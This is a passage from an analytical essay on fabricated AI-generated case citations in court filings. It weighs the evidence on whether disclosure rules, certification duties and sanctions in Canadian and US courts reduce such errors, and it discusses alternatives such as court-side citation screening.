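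The rule exempts the use of AI only for suggestions, and some filers may have used it that way, but that can't plausibly explain such a low number. If 1% of the filings had contained AI-generated text, about 280 should have carried a declaration. The duty also covers AI translations, and the court received more than 24,000 immigration filings that year.

The Federal Court tried to improve compliance with its requirement to declare AI use. *Fed. Ct. judges take to YouTube to address bar's & litigants' non-disclosure* (Schmitz, 2024) describes videos in which judges explained how to comply. In June 2025, an associate judge ordered an immigration lawyer to pay $100 for undisclosed AI use that had produced two fake cases. *CJ Crampton says Federal Court 'won't hesitate' to impose costs on lawyers* (Schmitz, 2025) reports that very few lawyers were making the declaration four months later, although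 Crampton said that more than half the room raised their hands when conference speakers asked who used AI.

Crampton hoped a declaration would prompt the other side to check citations more closely, but three or four declarations a year cannot have prompted many checks. Certifications may not be much more effective with people who do not know that AI invents cases. Macintosh Zheng points out that these people will sign in good faith.

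The effect of penalties is harder to judge, because nobody knows how many lawyers checked their work because they feared a penalty. In the same figures, courts penalized a smaller share of cases in 2026 than in 2025, although Langham describes a crackdown with fewer warnings. In 2025, 97 of the 524 US entries (19%) included a monetary sanction and 59 (11%) included a disciplinary referral. By late July 2026, 58 of that year's 668 entries (9%) included a monetary sanction and 21 (3%) included a referral. Some of the 2026 cases were still open, so the gap may narrow.

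A penalty also deters less when the chance of detection is low. Vaquill found a dollar amount in 158 of the 587 US lawyer entries, or 27%, with a median of $3,000. If courts detected and recorded 4% of faulty filings, as in year 2 of the made-up example, a lawyer who filed one would have about a 1% chance of having to pay. A lawyer thinking only of money might take that risk to save a day of checking. Losing a client or a license would cost far more, so publicity and referrals may deter more than fines.

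### The missing comparison

No published study appears to compare error rates in courts with and without AI orders, or in the same court before and after one. Individual failures are weak evidence of whether the orders work. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* describes a brief in the Southern District of Texas that cited only one real case, which the opponent had supplied. The court had issued a standing order warning people to check AI output, but only about two months before the judge sanctioned the lawyer, who may have filed the brief before seeing the order.

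The federal court in Chicago would be a good place to compare cases before judges with and without AI orders. *Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?* quotes a June 2023 order by Magistrate Judge Gabriel Fuentes of that court. The order requires parties to disclose which AI tool they used and how. Another judge there, Sharon Coleman, bans the use of AI to draft memoranda. Federal courts usually assign cases to judges largely at random, so the lawyers and disputes before these judges should resemble those before colleagues without an AI order.

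Researchers could take a random sample of filings from each group and check every citation against a complete database, without knowing which judge had the case. They should compare the share of filings with an error, not the number of sanctions, because a judge who writes an AI order may also look harder for fake cases. They should also analyze lawyers and self-represented litigants separately.

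The sample would have to be large. Suppose 1% of filings contain an invented case and an order cuts that to 0.5%. Researchers would need about 4,700 filings in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rate fell from 5% to 2.5%, about 900 in each group would be enough. Software could check citations against a database and flag possible inventions for a person to confirm.

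Even this study might underestimate the effect. A Chicago lawyer who starts checking citations because of one judge's order will probably check them for other judges too, which would make the two groups look alike. Comparing whole courts before and after a new rule would reduce this problem. The federal courts in Nebraska and Hawaii, for example, require everyone to disclose AI use and certify that they have verified the output. But models improve from month to month, so the comparison would also need similar courts that didn't change their rules.

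### Who bears the harm

| Who | What they lose | Evidence of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Clients | Motions, whole cases, or the lawyer they chose | Affable Avenue lost by default in *Flycatcher* |
| Self-represented litigants | Arguments, money, or claims that might have succeeded | Struck filings, fines and dismissals |
| Opponents | Legal fees for exposing false citations | About $10,000 in *Magpul* and nearly $39,000 in *Flycatcher* |
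| Courts | Time for checking citations and holding hearings | No total |
| Judges named on invented opinions | Reputation | No measure |
| Later readers of court decisions | Confidence that a cited case exists | Few known cases of spread |

The largest amount Vaquill found in a US case involving a lawyer was $110,204.38, in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. These amounts combine fines with fee awards. They exclude the costs to opponents who pay for the search and are never reimbursed, and the losses of clients who settle for less because their lawyer has lost the judge's trust. In AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), Charlotin notes that some lawyers still win because they were right on the merits, so not every client suffers.

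For courts, the evidence consists mainly of judges' complaints. Judge Marina Garcia Marmolejo, who decided the Texas case, wrote that her busy court had "scant resources to spare" for finding erroneous AI citations. Time a judge spends on an invented case delays other people's cases, but nobody seems to have measured how much time courts lose this way.

The harm to the public record looks small so far. According to the UNC Law Library, only one later court decision has cited *Varghese*, the invented opinion attached to the *Mata* decision, and it did so as a warning. By June 2026, courts had cited *Mata* more than 260 times. Lexis and Westlaw sometimes linked a fake citation to the real case that shared its number, but both have stopped linking suspected fakes. Invented material can still enter a ruling, as it did in the orders that Judges Neals and Wingate withdrew.

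Opposing parties also face costs that checking citations would not prevent, such as those Nippon Life says it incurred. Employment lawsuits by people without lawyers rose 49% in 2025, according to Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers (Strom, 2026, *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*). But some of these people have good claims they could not have brought before, and a defendant's bill for answering a good claim is not a harm that review should prevent.

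### Does review work?

Defenders of the present system can point out that recorded cases are rare. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* (2026) puts the number at about 955 among roughly 40 million US court cases since January 2023, or one in about 42,000. Charlotin also told Robert that he doesn't think there are many cases, "all things considered". But Clio sells software to law firms, and its ratio makes the problem look rarer than it is because many court cases, such as uncontested debt claims, never involve a brief that cites precedent.

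A better argument is that far more false cases would have come to light without review. At GPT-5.1's error rate, up to 74% of unchecked briefs with 20 citations would contain a false case. If US lawyers had filed just 10,000 such briefs in 2025, as many as 7,400 would have contained one, and opponents would have had good reason to look for them. The database has 207 entries for US lawyers that year. Most legal professionals use general-purpose AI tools, according to a survey that Hicks cites, so it seems likely that lawyers remove most invented cases before filing. The argument is weaker if few of them use AI to find cases, or if opponents usually settle the matter without telling the judge. It also does not apply to real cases that a brief misrepresents, which opponents are more likely to miss.

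Critics say the rules reach the wrong people. *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could* (National Law Review, 2026) argues that requiring another certificate will not change the behavior of a lawyer who already ignores Rule 11. Most of the recorded US cases involve people without lawyers, who never had the protection of professional review. Failures at firms with AI policies and training also support the critics, because those lawyers knew the risk.

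The more than 1,500 US cases do not establish the article's conclusion that disclosure requirements of all kinds are not working, because the total includes cases from courts without such requirements. The Canadian figures are better evidence against disclosure requirements, because they show that almost nobody complied. Critics of the duty to check have shown that it often fails, but they have not shown what share of errors it stops.

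### Alternatives to relying on the signer

Those who consider the existing duties adequate mostly want better guidance and enforcement. The Illinois Supreme Court, for example, advised judges against requiring disclosure because the professional conduct rules already cover AI, though several Illinois judges require it anyway. Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) mentions a proposal by Oliver Roberts to make courts report AI-related sanctions to the office that administers the federal courts. Those reports would produce a more complete count than one researcher can, but the count would still include only people who were caught.

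The National Law Review article proposes that lawyers submit a copy of every case they cite, and that the filing system reject any document with a copy missing. The article says that a hallucinated citation could never pass because there would be no text to copy. *Mata* is a counterexample, because ChatGPT generated the copies that LoDuca submitted. The system would therefore have to compare each copy with a trusted database, and then the lawyer's copy would add little.

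Submitting copies would still make some lawyers open their sources, and opponents wouldn't have to search for them. Shay Elbaum's narrower proposal, also in Lawyer Ex Machina, would require copies only of unpublished cases. These are often the hardest to find without a paid subscription, so the rule would give most of the benefit with much less paper.

Liu and colleagues favor free public access to all court opinions, with official page numbers. Canada's experience suggests that access alone is not enough. Canadians already have free access to court decisions through CanLII, yet the number of decisions flagging fake cases rose more than tenfold between 2024 and 2025. Free access lets people check citations, but someone who trusts the chatbot has no reason to do so. Free access may also have raised the count by making fakes easier for judges to spot.

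Liu and colleagues found that courts' instructions for self-represented litigants do not mention AI, citing a New Jersey guide from December 2024 as an example. They want the guides to explain the risk and the possible penalties, and to show people how to verify a citation. They also want companies that offer free chatbots to build in citation checks or switch legal questions to a stronger model. These changes would help people who never read a court's rules.

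Another proposal is for courts to screen documents at or before filing. This is close to current practice, since a court in Los Angeles County has worked with Stanford on AI tools that look for defects in requests for default judgments. Screening would not depend on a filer's honesty or knowledge of the rules. But free databases have gaps, so a system that automatically rejected every unmatched citation would turn away valid filings. It would be safer for the court to warn the filer about citations the system could not find and ask for a copy of the source or a correction before the document reached the judge or the opponent.
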